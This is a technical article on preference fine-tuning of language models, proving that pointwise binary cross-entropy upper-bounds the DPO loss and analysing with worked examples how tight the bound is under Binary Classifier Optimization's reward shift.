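# Binary cross-entropy as an upper bound on the DPO loss, and how tight the bound is

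## What are the two losses, and why compare them?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on human judgements of its answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one of which a person preferred, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, and that simplicity made it popular. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant.

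A simpler approach uses single answers marked good or bad, instead of pairs, and trains a binary classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's output is computed from the language model's own probabilities, so training the classifier trains the language model. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) gave a theory for this approach in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the ACL conference in 2025, and named their refined version of it Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO). Their central claim is that the classifier's loss, binary cross-entropy (BCE), always exceeds the DPO loss on the same answers. From this they infer that training the classifier implicitly minimises the DPO loss as well. This inference needs more care than the inequality itself, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

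### Preference pairs and thumbs

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. An annotator reads both answers and picks one. Some interfaces ask for a graded judgement, such as a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce the grades to a plain choice before training. The label is relative, and as Lambert points out, it still carries information when both answers are right or both are wrong.

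Pairs are expensive because somebody has to generate two answers to the same prompt and pay a person to read both. Lambert mentions budgets of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and his example of a smaller contract with a data vendor comes to about $500,000. Binary feedback, however, is a by-product of ordinary use. Jung and colleagues note that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A user can click one after reading a single answer.

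The two kinds of data differ in content as well as price. Someone comparing two bad answers still picks a winner, but would give both a thumbs-down if rating them separately. Two thumbs-up on answers to different prompts do not show which answer is better. A method trained on one kind of data does not automatically learn what it would have learned from the other, so a mathematical link between the two losses would be useful.

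### From a reward to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward R(x, y), and that answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability

sigmoid(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

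RLHF then looks for a language model that earns high reward without straying far from where it began. Call the model in training the policy, π, and the frozen model it starts from the reference policy, π_ref. The objective is to maximise

average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over answers that the policy itself generates. The KL divergence is the average, over those same answers, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The positive number β sets the price of departure. Without that price, Rafailov and colleagues explain, the policy could drift to kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

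This objective has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they combine into the average of R − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − R/β. Now define a new distribution over answers:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = sum over all answers y of π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

The normaliser Z(x), or partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise for each prompt then equals KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π_opt, which is the reference policy with each answer weighted up or down according to its reward.

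Nobody can readily compute π_opt from this formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues got round the obstacle by reading the equation in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Two answers to the same prompt carry the same term, the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, and so the term cancels. What remains needs nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply. For any policy π, the remaining part is the implicit reward:

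r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

It is positive when the policy gives an answer more probability than the reference policy does, and negative when it gives less. Write r_w for the implicit reward of the chosen answer, r_l for that of the rejected one, and m = r_w − r_l for the margin between them. Fitting the policy to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood then means minimising, for each pair,

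DPO loss = −log sigmoid(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)).

The KL constraint is now implicit in the use of the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes, and no longer has a separate penalty term.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can drop β log Z(x) without losing generality. Two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. In each set of reward functions related this way, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward, the one for which Z(x) equals 1. The absolute level of the implicit reward is therefore just a convention, as long as the loss subtracts one reward from another.

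### The BCE loss, and a confusion of names

The classifier in the simpler approach does not subtract. It treats the implicit reward of a single answer as a logit, the number that a sigmoid converts into a probability, and takes sigmoid(r) as the probability that the answer is good. An answer with label 1 (good) contributes −log sigmoid(r) to the loss. An answer with label 0 (bad) contributes −log(1 − sigmoid(r)), which equals log(1 + exp(r)). For comparison with DPO, Jung and colleagues give the chosen answer in each pair the label 1 and the rejected answer the label 0, and add the two terms:

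BCE loss = log(1 + exp(−r_w)) + log(1 + exp(r_l)).

Unlike the DPO loss, the BCE loss depends on the absolute level of the reward. A logit of zero means even odds, so this classifier rates an answer as probably good exactly when the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference policy does. The derivation of DPO gives no reason to put the boundary between good and bad answers at that point. BCO therefore subtracts a reward shift, delta, from every implicit reward before computing the loss. When delta is zero, the BCO loss is the plain BCE loss above.

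Both losses are binary cross-entropies, but they classify different things. The DPO loss is pairwise. It classifies a pair of answers, using the margin between their implicit rewards as the logit, and the classes are "the first answer won" and "the second answer won". The BCE loss is pointwise, which means it classifies one answer at a time, using that answer's own implicit reward as the logit. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as optimising "a simple binary cross entropy objective", and *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) spells out the equivalence. The two implicit rewards in a pair are converted into two probabilities that sum to 1, and the label assigns all the weight to the chosen answer. The cross-entropy between that label and those probabilities is exactly the DPO loss. From here on, "BCE loss" always means the pointwise one.

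Developers have long used binary cross-entropy to train pointwise classifiers for mathematics problems. These classifiers, which Lambert calls outcome reward models, learn to predict whether a solution is correct, and training them doesn't require a second solution to the same problem. They have a separate output for the score. In the BCE loss here, the score is instead a ratio of the language model's own probabilities, so lowering the loss changes what the model generates.

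### One pair from log-probabilities to losses

A language model's log-probability for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Suppose the policy and the reference policy give the following totals for one invented pair of answers. β is 0.1, the value Jung and colleagues report for their training runs.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −42 | −61 |
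| Log-probability under the reference policy | −50 | −57 |
| Difference (log of the ratio) | +8 | −4 |
| Implicit reward (β times the difference) | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The margin is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the policy implies a 77% chance that the chosen answer wins, and the DPO loss is log(1 + exp(−1.2)) = 0.263. The BCE loss adds log(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.371 for the chosen answer and log(1 + exp(−0.4)) = 0.513 for the rejected answer, for a total of 0.884. It exceeds the DPO loss by 0.621.

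Suppose instead that training had brought the policy's log-probabilities to −62 for the chosen answer and −81 for the rejected one, so that both became less likely than under the reference policy. The implicit rewards are −1.2 and −2.4. The margin is still 1.2 and the DPO loss is still 0.263, but the BCE loss rises to 1.463 + 0.087 = 1.550 because the classifier now gives the chosen answer less than a 50% chance of being good. Lambert describes a similar pattern in DPO training, which tends to lower the probability of both answers but lowers the rejected one's more.

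Before training, the policy is a copy of the reference policy, so every probability ratio is 1 and every implicit reward, which is proportional to the ratio's logarithm, is 0. The DPO loss then equals log 2 ≈ 0.693 on every pair, and the BCE loss equals 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386 because it adds two terms, one for each answer. Software that averages over answers would show 0.693 for both losses, but half the BCE loss is not always an upper bound on the DPO loss. The two losses also have the same gradient at this point, so the first training step raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's with the same weight of β/2. The gradients differ only once the implicit rewards have moved away from zero.

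### What an upper bound is good for

A surrogate loss is minimised in place of another loss that is harder to minimise or cannot be computed from the data. The DPO loss is already a surrogate. Users of preference data most directly want to reduce the ranking error, which is the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer no higher than the other. For a single pair, this error is a step function of the margin m, equal to 1 when m is zero or negative and 0 when m is positive. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so it can't guide training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, show that several preference-training methods amount to replacing the step with a convex curve from classification theory. DPO uses the logistic curve log(1 + exp(−m)), and other methods use the hinge or the squared loss.

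The BCE loss is then a surrogate for the DPO loss, which is itself a surrogate, but this second substitution is made for a different reason. The DPO loss is easy enough to minimise when the data contains pairs of answers. With only thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, there may be just one answer per prompt, and so no margin to compute.

Because the BCE loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, a BCE loss of 0.2 on some set of pairs guarantees a DPO loss below 0.2 on them, without anyone having to calculate it. The bound is less useful when the BCE loss is high. In the worked example, the BCE loss of 0.884 guarantees only that the DPO loss is below 0.884, which doesn't establish any improvement, since the untrained model's DPO loss is already 0.693. The bound guarantees an improvement only once the BCE loss falls below 0.693, half its starting value.

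An upper bound can also have its minimum at a different point from the function it bounds. The curve t² + (t − 1)² never dips below t², but its minimum is at t = 1/2, while the minimum of t² is at 0. Minimising the upper curve therefore limits how high the lower one can be but doesn't find its minimum. Jung and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that minimising an upper bound does not always amount to minimising the original objective, and they call for further study of the gap's practical effect. That effect may be modest, since Lambert, who lists BCO among the many variants of DPO, judges the choice of algorithm far less important than the initial model and the data.

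The claim about BCE and DPO therefore raises three questions, and answering yes to the first does not settle the other two. Is the BCE loss at least as large as the DPO loss for every policy and every pair? If so, is the bound tight, meaning that the gap is small for the policies that training produces? And does minimising the BCE loss lead to the same model as minimising the DPO loss?

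## Is binary cross-entropy always at least as large as the DPO loss?

Yes, binary cross-entropy is strictly larger than the DPO loss for every pair of answers and every policy. Jung and colleagues state this for the average over a set of pairs in Theorem 1 of their paper, and derive it from a lemma about the sigmoid function.

### Proof by multiplying out

To keep the formulas short, write a for the chosen answer's implicit reward and b for the rejected answer's, so that m = a − b. In this notation the two losses are

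BCE loss = log(1 + exp(−a)) + log(1 + exp(b))

DPO loss = log(1 + exp(b − a)).

A sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the BCE loss equals log[(1 + exp(−a))(1 + exp(b))]. Multiplying out the product gives

(1 + exp(−a))(1 + exp(b)) = 1 + exp(b − a) + exp(−a) + exp(b).

The DPO loss is the logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right, 1 + exp(b − a). The other two terms are exponentials and therefore positive, so the product is larger than 1 + exp(b − a). Because the logarithm is increasing, the BCE loss is larger than the DPO loss. This holds for each pair, and therefore for the average over any set of pairs, which is Theorem 1.

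In the earlier worked example, with rewards of 0.8 and −0.4, the four terms sum to 1 + 0.301 + 0.449 + 0.670 = 2.421. The logarithm of this total is the BCE loss, 0.884. The first two terms sum to 1.301, whose logarithm is the DPO loss, 0.263.

Jung and colleagues put the lemma in terms of sigmoids. For all real numbers x and y,

log sigmoid(x + y) > log sigmoid(x) + log sigmoid(y).

When x = a and y = −b, the left side is the negative of the DPO loss, and the right side is the negative of the BCE loss because 1 − sigmoid(b) = sigmoid(−b).

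The first version of the paper, from 2024, closes the logarithm's bracket too early in the proof of this lemma. It gives the right side as −log(1 + exp(−(x + y))) + exp(−x) + exp(−y), with the last two terms outside the logarithm. Taken literally, that line would prove the opposite of the lemma, because it makes the right side larger than the left. For the worked example it gives +0.856 instead of the correct −0.884, although the logarithm of a product of two probabilities can't be positive. The 2025 version moves the bracket to the right place, and the lemma is true in both versions.

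Because of where the bracket sits, the quantity that Jung and colleagues call the error term, exp(−a) + exp(b), is the excess inside the logarithm, not the gap between the losses. In the worked example, the error term is 1.120 and the gap is 0.621.

### Proof by probability

The algebra shows that the BCE loss is larger but gives little idea of why. A second proof shows that the gap is the negative logarithm of a probability.

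Suppose each answer is either good or bad, independently of the other, and is good with probability equal to the sigmoid of its implicit reward. The chosen answer is then good with probability sigmoid(a) = exp(a) / (1 + exp(a)) and bad with probability 1 / (1 + exp(a)). The same formulas apply to the rejected answer, with b in place of a. Because the answers are independent, the probability of each combination is a product of two such fractions, and all four products have the same denominator, D = (1 + exp(a))(1 + exp(b)). The table lists the four probabilities, with values for the two pairs of rewards from the worked example.

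| Outcome | Probability | Rewards 0.8 and −0.4 | Rewards −1.2 and −2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers good | exp(a + b) / D | 27.7% | 1.9% |
| Chosen good, rejected bad | exp(a) / D | 41.3% | 21.2% |
| Chosen bad, rejected good | exp(b) / D | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Both answers bad | 1 / D | 18.6% | 70.5% |

The BCE loss is the negative log-probability of the second row, "chosen good, rejected bad":

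−log[sigmoid(a) · (1 − sigmoid(b))] = −log sigmoid(a) − log(1 − sigmoid(b)) = BCE loss.

Now suppose someone reveals that exactly one of the two answers is good, without revealing which. Only the two middle rows remain possible, and their total probability is

P(exactly one good) = (exp(a) + exp(b)) / D.

Given that information, the probability that the good answer is the chosen one is the second row divided by this total. D cancels, and dividing the top and bottom by exp(a) leaves a sigmoid:

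P(chosen good, rejected bad | exactly one good) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)) = sigmoid(m).

The negative logarithm of sigmoid(m) is the DPO loss. "Chosen good, rejected bad" is one of the ways in which exactly one answer can be good, so its probability factors into

P(chosen good, rejected bad) = P(exactly one good) · P(chosen good, rejected bad | exactly one good).

Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

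BCE loss = −log P(exactly one good) + DPO loss.

The gap is therefore −log P(exactly one good). When the rewards are finite, there is always some chance that both answers are good or both are bad, so this probability is below 1 and the gap is positive.

The two numerical columns illustrate the identity. Exactly one answer is good with probability 53.7% in the first case and 27.6% in the second, and the negative logarithms are 0.621 and 1.287. Adding the DPO loss of 0.263 to each gives the BCE losses of 0.884 and 1.550. Given that exactly one answer is good, it is the chosen one with probability 77% in both cases, so the DPO loss is the same. The BCE loss is higher in the second case because that policy implies a 70.5% chance that both answers are bad, while the data labels one of them good.

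The proof uses the independence assumption but doesn't require real answers to be independent. Two answers to an easy prompt, for example, will often both be good. The proof only requires the formulas for the probabilities to match the formulas for the losses, and they do for any a and b.

### What the theorem needs

The inequality requires both losses to use the same a and b, which means the same policy, reference policy and β. A BCE loss of 0.2 for one policy therefore doesn't limit the DPO loss of another. The theorem also doesn't imply that the policy with the lower BCE loss has the lower DPO loss. The inequality holds at every point in training, and its proof involves no minimisation, although the statement of Theorem 1 contains the word "minimizing".

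Both losses must also be averaged over the same pairs. A low BCE loss on the training pairs limits the DPO loss only on those pairs, so a guarantee for held-out pairs requires computing the BCE loss on them. A program can still process the two answers in a pair at different times, because the BCE loss is the sum of an average over chosen answers and an average over rejected answers. Jung and colleagues use this split to extend the bound to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, on the strong assumption that both sets of answers come from the same distribution of pairs.

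The theorem doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. The model gives a reason to want a low DPO loss, but the inequality compares two functions of a and b and holds whether or not human choices follow the model. It also holds when a and b are scores from a separate reward model instead of implicit rewards.

The bound doesn't require correct labels either. If the annotator in the worked example had chosen the wrong answer, the chosen answer would have a reward of −0.4 and the rejected answer 0.8. The BCE loss would be 2.084 and the DPO loss 1.463. Both are much higher than before, but the gap is still 0.621, because the probability that exactly one answer is good doesn't depend on which one the annotator preferred.

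Finally, the theorem holds for any policy, however bad, provided that the policy and the reference policy both give each answer a probability above zero, so that the rewards are finite. It holds even for a policy fitted to reversed labels, so a low BCE loss is evidence that the policy fits its labels well, not that its answers are good.

### Shifting both rewards

The bound survives BCO's reward shift, delta, because subtracting the same number from both rewards leaves the margin, and with it the DPO loss, unchanged. Applying the lemma to the shifted rewards, a − delta and b − delta, gives

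log(1 + exp(−(a − delta))) + log(1 + exp(b − delta)) > log(1 + exp(−m)).

Jung and colleagues prove this for a constant delta, but the proof treats each pair separately, so delta may also vary between pairs, for instance with the prompt. The only condition is that both answers in a pair get the same shift. A poor choice of delta can make the bound too loose to be useful, but the bound still holds. In the worked example, a shift of 3 gives a BCE loss of 2.338, while the DPO loss stays at 0.263.

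The bound can fail if the chosen and rejected rewards are shifted by different amounts. An untrained policy has both rewards at zero and a DPO loss of 0.693. Subtracting −5 from the chosen reward and 5 from the rejected reward produces logits of 5 and −5, and the BCE loss drops to 0.013, below the DPO loss. The classifier appears to separate the two answers almost perfectly, but the separation comes entirely from the shifts.

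A milder form of this problem could arise in practice. Jung and colleagues set delta from a moving average of the rewards, so it drifts during training. If a pair's chosen answer appears in one batch and its rejected answer in a later one, the two get slightly different shifts. The effect is limited, because the DPO loss changes by less than the margin does. If the shifts differ by 0.05, the DPO loss can exceed the BCE loss by at most 0.05.

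### Adding the two terms or averaging them

Theorem 1 concerns the sum of the chosen answer's term and the rejected answer's term for each pair. Standard software usually reports the mean over all answers instead. PyTorch's *BCEWithLogitsLoss* does this by default, according to its documentation. A batch of 32 pairs contains 64 answers, so the default divides the total by 64, while the BCE loss per pair divides it by 32. The default output is therefore half the BCE loss.

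Half the BCE loss is still an upper bound on the DPO loss when the policy ranks the pair correctly or gives both answers the same reward, that is, when m is at least 0. To see this, let f(z) = log(1 + exp(z)). The BCE loss is then f(−a) + f(b), and the DPO loss is f(−m). The curve f is convex, which means that the average of its values at two points is never below its value halfway between them. The point halfway between −a and b is (b − a)/2, or −m/2, so

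half the BCE loss = [f(−a) + f(b)] / 2 ≥ f(−m/2).

The curve f is also increasing. When m is at least 0, −m/2 is at least as large as −m, so f(−m/2) is at least as large as the DPO loss, f(−m). In this case, binary cross-entropy equals the DPO loss only when both rewards are zero, as they are before training.

For a misranked pair, where m is negative, the inequality in the last step reverses, and the halved bound can fail. Suppose the chosen answer has a reward of −2 and the rejected answer a reward of 2. Half the BCE loss is log(1 + exp(2)) = 2.13, which is below the DPO loss of log(1 + exp(4)) = 4.02. The full BCE loss, 4.25, is still above it. The halved bound does hold for some misranked pairs. With rewards of 5 for the chosen answer and 6 for the rejected one, half the BCE loss is 3.00 and the DPO loss is 1.31. But for every negative margin, the halved bound fails when the two rewards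 are equally far from zero on opposite sides.

Half the BCE loss does bound f(−m/2) from above on every pair. This is the DPO loss for the same policy with β halved, since the implicit rewards and the margin m are proportional to β.

The choice between adding and averaging has little effect on training. Halving a loss doesn't move its minimum, and AdamW, the optimiser that Jung and colleagues used, largely cancels constant factors when it rescales gradients. But the choice does change the threshold below which the BCE loss guarantees an improvement on the untrained model, which is 0.693 for the sum and 0.347 for the average.

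Doubling the average loss gives the BCE loss only if the batch contains equal numbers of good and bad answers. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, the documentation for a ready-made BCO implementation, specifies unpaired data, which may contain more of one kind of answer than the other. If 90% of the answers are good, doubling the overall average gives the good answers' average loss a weight of 1.8 and the bad answers' a weight of 0.2. The safe procedure is to average the losses for good and bad answers separately and then add the two averages, as Jung and colleagues do in their formula for the BCO loss.

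The same caution applies to weights set deliberately, which PyTorch's function accepts for individual examples. Weights above 1 only raise the BCE loss, so the bound still holds. With a fixed weight below 1 on either term, the bound fails for some pairs. For example, if the rejected answer has a weight of 0.5 and the rewards are 0 for the chosen answer and 10 for the rejected one, the weighted BCE loss is 5.69 and the DPO loss is 10.00.

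## How large is the gap, and what does shifting the reward do to it?

The gap for one pair depends only on the margin between the two rewards and the distance from their midpoint to delta. BCO's reward shift changes only that distance. When delta is at the midpoint, a wide margin makes the gap small, but BCO uses the same delta for every pair, whatever the pair's midpoint.

### The exact gap for one pair

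As before, a and b are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and m = a − b. Write c for the midpoint minus delta, so that c = (a + b)/2 − delta. The shifted rewards are then

a − delta = c + m/2 and b − delta = c − m/2.

Multiplying out the BCE loss, as in the proof of the inequality, gives the logarithm of a sum of four terms: 1, exp(−m), exp(−c − m/2) and exp(c − m/2). The DPO loss is the logarithm of the first two alone. Subtracting one logarithm from the other gives

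gap = log[1 + (exp(−c − m/2) + exp(c − m/2)) / (1 + exp(−m))].

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(m/2) turns the top into exp(c) + exp(−c) and the bottom into exp(m/2) + exp(−m/2). Each is twice a hyperbolic cosine, cosh(z) = (exp(z) + exp(−z))/2, and therefore

gap = log(1 + cosh(c) / cosh(m/2)).

Cosh equals 1 at zero and rises symmetrically on both sides. The gap therefore grows as delta moves away from the midpoint, and shrinks as the two rewards move apart. In the earlier worked example, with rewards of 0.8 and −0.4 and no shift, c is 0.2 and m is 1.2. The formula gives log(1 + 1.020/1.185) = 0.621, the same gap as before.

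The next table sets c to zero, which places delta exactly at the midpoint.

| Margin m | DPO loss | BCE loss | Gap | BCE loss divided by DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.948 | 0.635 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.627 | 0.500 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.254 | 0.236 | 14 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 108 |

As the margin m grows, the difference between the BCE and DPO losses vanishes but their ratio grows without limit, so the bound becomes tight only in absolute terms. For large m, the DPO loss is close to exp(−m) and the gap is close to 2 exp(−m/2), about twice the square root of the DPO loss. When the DPO loss is small, its square root is much larger than the loss itself, so the gap makes up almost all of the BCE loss.

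The gap matters to anyone who uses the BCE loss to guarantee a low DPO loss. The DPO loss falls to 0.01 at a margin of 4.6, but the BCE loss doesn't reach 0.01, and so can't guarantee that result, until the margin is 10.6.

The gap is the same for m and −m because cosh is symmetric. When c is zero, a pair with a margin of −8, which the policy ranks very wrongly, has the same gap of 0.036 as a pair with a margin of 8. Its DPO loss is 8.000 and its BCE loss is 8.036, so the bound is tight in both absolute and relative terms. For a given c, the gap is largest when the policy gives both answers the same reward.

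### When delta is off centre

With rewards of −2.5 and −3.5 and delta at zero, the margin is 1 and the DPO loss is 0.31, as in the second row of the table, but c is −3. The BCE loss is 2.61 instead of 0.95, and the gap is 2.30. Nearly all of the BCE loss comes from the chosen answer, whose reward is far below delta. Setting delta to −3 brings the gap back to 0.635.

Delta is well placed when it lies between the two rewards, which keeps the gap below log 2 ≈ 0.693, whatever the margin. The gap equals log 2 when delta coincides with one of the rewards, because c is then m/2 or −m/2 and the two cosh terms are equal. The gap is larger when delta lies outside the rewards, and well outside, it grows by almost 1 for every further unit of distance.

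Jung and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that the delta that minimizes the error term for a pair is the pair's midpoint. With the shift, the error term is exp(−(a − delta)) + exp(b − delta). One proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM), by which the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, with equality only when the numbers are equal. Delta cancels in the product of the two exponentials, leaving exp(b − a) = exp(−m), so the error term is at least 2 exp(−m/2). It reaches this minimum when −(a − delta) = b − delta, which means delta = (a + b)/2.

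The exact formula gives the same answer, since cosh(c) is smallest at c = 0. The remaining gap is log(1 + 1/cosh(m/2)), shown in the gap column of the table, and no shift that applies equally to both answers can make it smaller. For the earlier pair with rewards of −1.2 and −2.4, the best shift is −1.8, which reduces the gap from 1.287 to 0.612.

### One delta for many pairs

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contain no pairs, so there are no midpoints to compute. Jung and colleagues instead set delta halfway between the mean reward of the good answers and the mean reward of the bad answers. On paired data this is the mean of the midpoints. They keep delta as an exponential moving average, which each new batch of answers moves towards its own average. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, do the same with pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and treat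 delta as a constant when they compute gradients.

The average has to include both good and bad answers. *GuardPaint* (2026), which applies the BCO loss to the safety of image generators, argues that a related method misplaces the boundary between the classes because it averages over safe examples only. For a single pair, averaging over good answers alone would set delta to the chosen answer's reward, and the gap would stay at 0.693 however wide the margin became.

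Theorem 4 guarantees that delta gives a tighter bound only when each pair has its own delta. If one pair has a midpoint of −2 and another has 2, no single delta is right for both. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) repeats the usual account, which is that delta tightens the bound.

Midpoints can be expected to differ between prompts because the implicit reward omits the term β log Z(x) from the derivation of DPO. Suppose an answer counts as good when its hidden reward R exceeds some threshold T. The matching threshold for the implicit reward is then T − β log Z(x), which varies with the prompt. Lin and Han interpret delta as a stand-in for β log Z(x). The comparison is useful, although the sign is reversed and a single delta can represent only a typical value of the term. A prompt-dependent shift could match the term more closely, but it would have to be estimated.

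The spread of the midpoints therefore determines how far the remaining gap exceeds the values in the table. When the distance c between a pair's midpoint and delta is small, the pair's excess gap is approximately c² / (2 + 2 cosh(m/2)). For equal margins, the average excess is then proportional to the mean squared distance of the midpoints from delta. Three pairs with a margin of 2 and midpoints of −1, 0 and 1 have an average gap of 0.629 when delta is zero, compared with 0.500 if each pair had its own delta. Wider margins make the gap less sensitive to the spread, because delta can then lie between the rewards of many pairs.

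### The best single delta is a fitted intercept

For a fixed policy, the DPO loss doesn't depend on delta, so the delta that minimises the average gap also minimises the average BCE loss. Logistic regression can find this delta. It models the probability of a binary label as sigmoid(slope × input + intercept), and fits the slope and intercept by minimising binary cross-entropy. Here the input is the implicit reward, the slope is fixed at 1, and the best delta is the negative of the fitted intercept.

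Setting the derivative of the average BCE loss to zero gives a condition for this delta:

average over pairs of [sigmoid(a − delta) + sigmoid(b − delta)] = 1.

The left side is the number of good answers per pair that the classifier predicts. The right side is the number in the labels, which is one because every pair has exactly one chosen answer. At the best delta, the classifier predicts the correct proportion of good answers, even if it misidentifies which answers are good.

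The mean midpoint satisfies this condition when the midpoints lie symmetrically around their mean and the pairs on each side have similar margins. Otherwise it is an approximation, and outliers can make it a poor one. A pair with an extreme midpoint moves the mean in proportion to its distance, but its influence on the fitted intercept is bounded because the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1.

The table compares four values of delta for ten invented pairs, all with a margin of 2. Nine pairs have a midpoint of 0 and one has a midpoint of 10.

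| Choice of delta | Delta | Average gap | Average error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0 | 1.34 | 811 |
| Fitted intercept | 0.28 | 1.32 | 611 |
| Mean midpoint | 1.00 | 1.41 | 299 |
| Smallest average error term | 3.90 | 3.05 | 33 |

In this example, BCO's choice of delta makes the bound slightly looser than no shift would, so shifting by the mean midpoint is not guaranteed to tighten the bound. The example is deliberately lopsided, though, and the mean midpoint is far better than zero when most midpoints have drifted in the same direction. Fitting the intercept directly would give the tightest bound, and this takes a one-dimensional search using rewards the training program has already computed.

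### The error term is not the gap

The last two columns of the table move in opposite directions. From the first row to the last, the average error term falls by 96% while the average gap more than doubles. The exact relation for one pair is

gap = log(1 + error term / (1 + exp(−m))).

With m fixed, the gap and the error term rise and fall together, so for a single pair, the theorem's best delta minimizes both. The same delta need not minimize both averages over many pairs. A large error term counts in full towards the average error term, but the logarithm compresses its contribution to the average gap. A single outlying pair can therefore dominate the average error term.

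The error term and the gap also respond differently to ranking mistakes. When c is zero, the error term is 2 exp(−m/2). For a badly misranked pair with a margin of −8, it is 109, although the gap is only 0.036. If training then raises the margin from −8 to 0, the error term drops to 2 while the gap rises to 0.693. A large error term may mean that the bound is loose or that the policy ranks the pair wrongly, and only the gap distinguishes these cases.

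The error term is always larger than the gap, so a very small error term proves that the bound is tight, but a falling one doesn't prove that the bound is getting tighter. This limits what we can conclude from the error-term curves that Jung and colleagues plot for their training runs.

### Does training tighten the bound?

Jung and colleagues argue that the bound becomes tighter as the BCE loss falls, because the reward of the chosen answer rises and the reward of the rejected answer falls, which shrinks the error term.

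This is correct in the limit. The gap is always smaller than the BCE loss because the DPO loss is positive, so if a pair's BCE loss approaches zero, its gap does too. Earlier in training, the BCE loss can fall while the gap grows. Suppose training with no shift lowers a pair's chosen reward from 0 to −0.75 and its rejected reward from 0 to −2.75. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, but both rewards are below delta. The BCE loss falls from 1.386 to 1.199 and the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127, but the gap rises from 0.693 to 1.072.

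Every pair starts with a gap of 0.693. By the test above, training has tightened the bound on a pair exactly when delta now lies between the pair's two rewards. A growing margin isn't enough. If the chosen reward stays at −2.5 and delta at 0 while the rejected reward falls without limit, the margin grows and the DPO loss goes to zero, but the gap rises towards 2.58, which is the chosen answer's own term in the BCE loss and can't be reduced by lowering the rejected reward.

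One reason to expect a downward drift comes from the definition of the implicit reward, as Jung and colleagues explain in an appendix. For answers sampled from the reference policy, the average implicit reward is

average of β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

So if both answers in each pair came from the reference policy, we would expect the average midpoint to fall below zero and keep falling as the policy moved further from the reference. Keeping delta at zero would then become a worse choice as training progressed.

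Experiments with DPO have often found that the preferred answers become less probable during training. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) shows a run in which the margin keeps growing while the implicit reward of the preferred answers gradually falls. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts for four passes through the data (epochs). Of the preferred answers whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% became less probable in each of the next three.

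How much such a drift widens the gap depends on β. Pipano and colleagues used a β of 0.01, so an answer's log-probability has to fall by 100 before its implicit reward falls by 1. A smaller β shrinks both margins and midpoints, so the gap stays near its starting value of 0.693 for longer.

The gap can be small even when the midpoint is far below zero. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models that take both images and text as input, with a β of 0.1. Its DPO run ended with a chosen reward of about +2 and a rejected reward of about −25. The midpoint is −11.5, but zero still lies between the two rewards. If we treat these averages as a single pair, the gap with no shift is only 0.13, and moving delta to the midpoint would reduce it to about 0.000003. The paper's own method ended with rewards of about +10 and −20, a similar margin, and its gap with no shift would be about 0.00005.

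The position of the nearer reward therefore matters more than the midpoint. If both rewards in the DPO run had fallen by another 4, to −2 and −29, the margin and the DPO loss would stay the same, but the gap with no shift would be 2.13.

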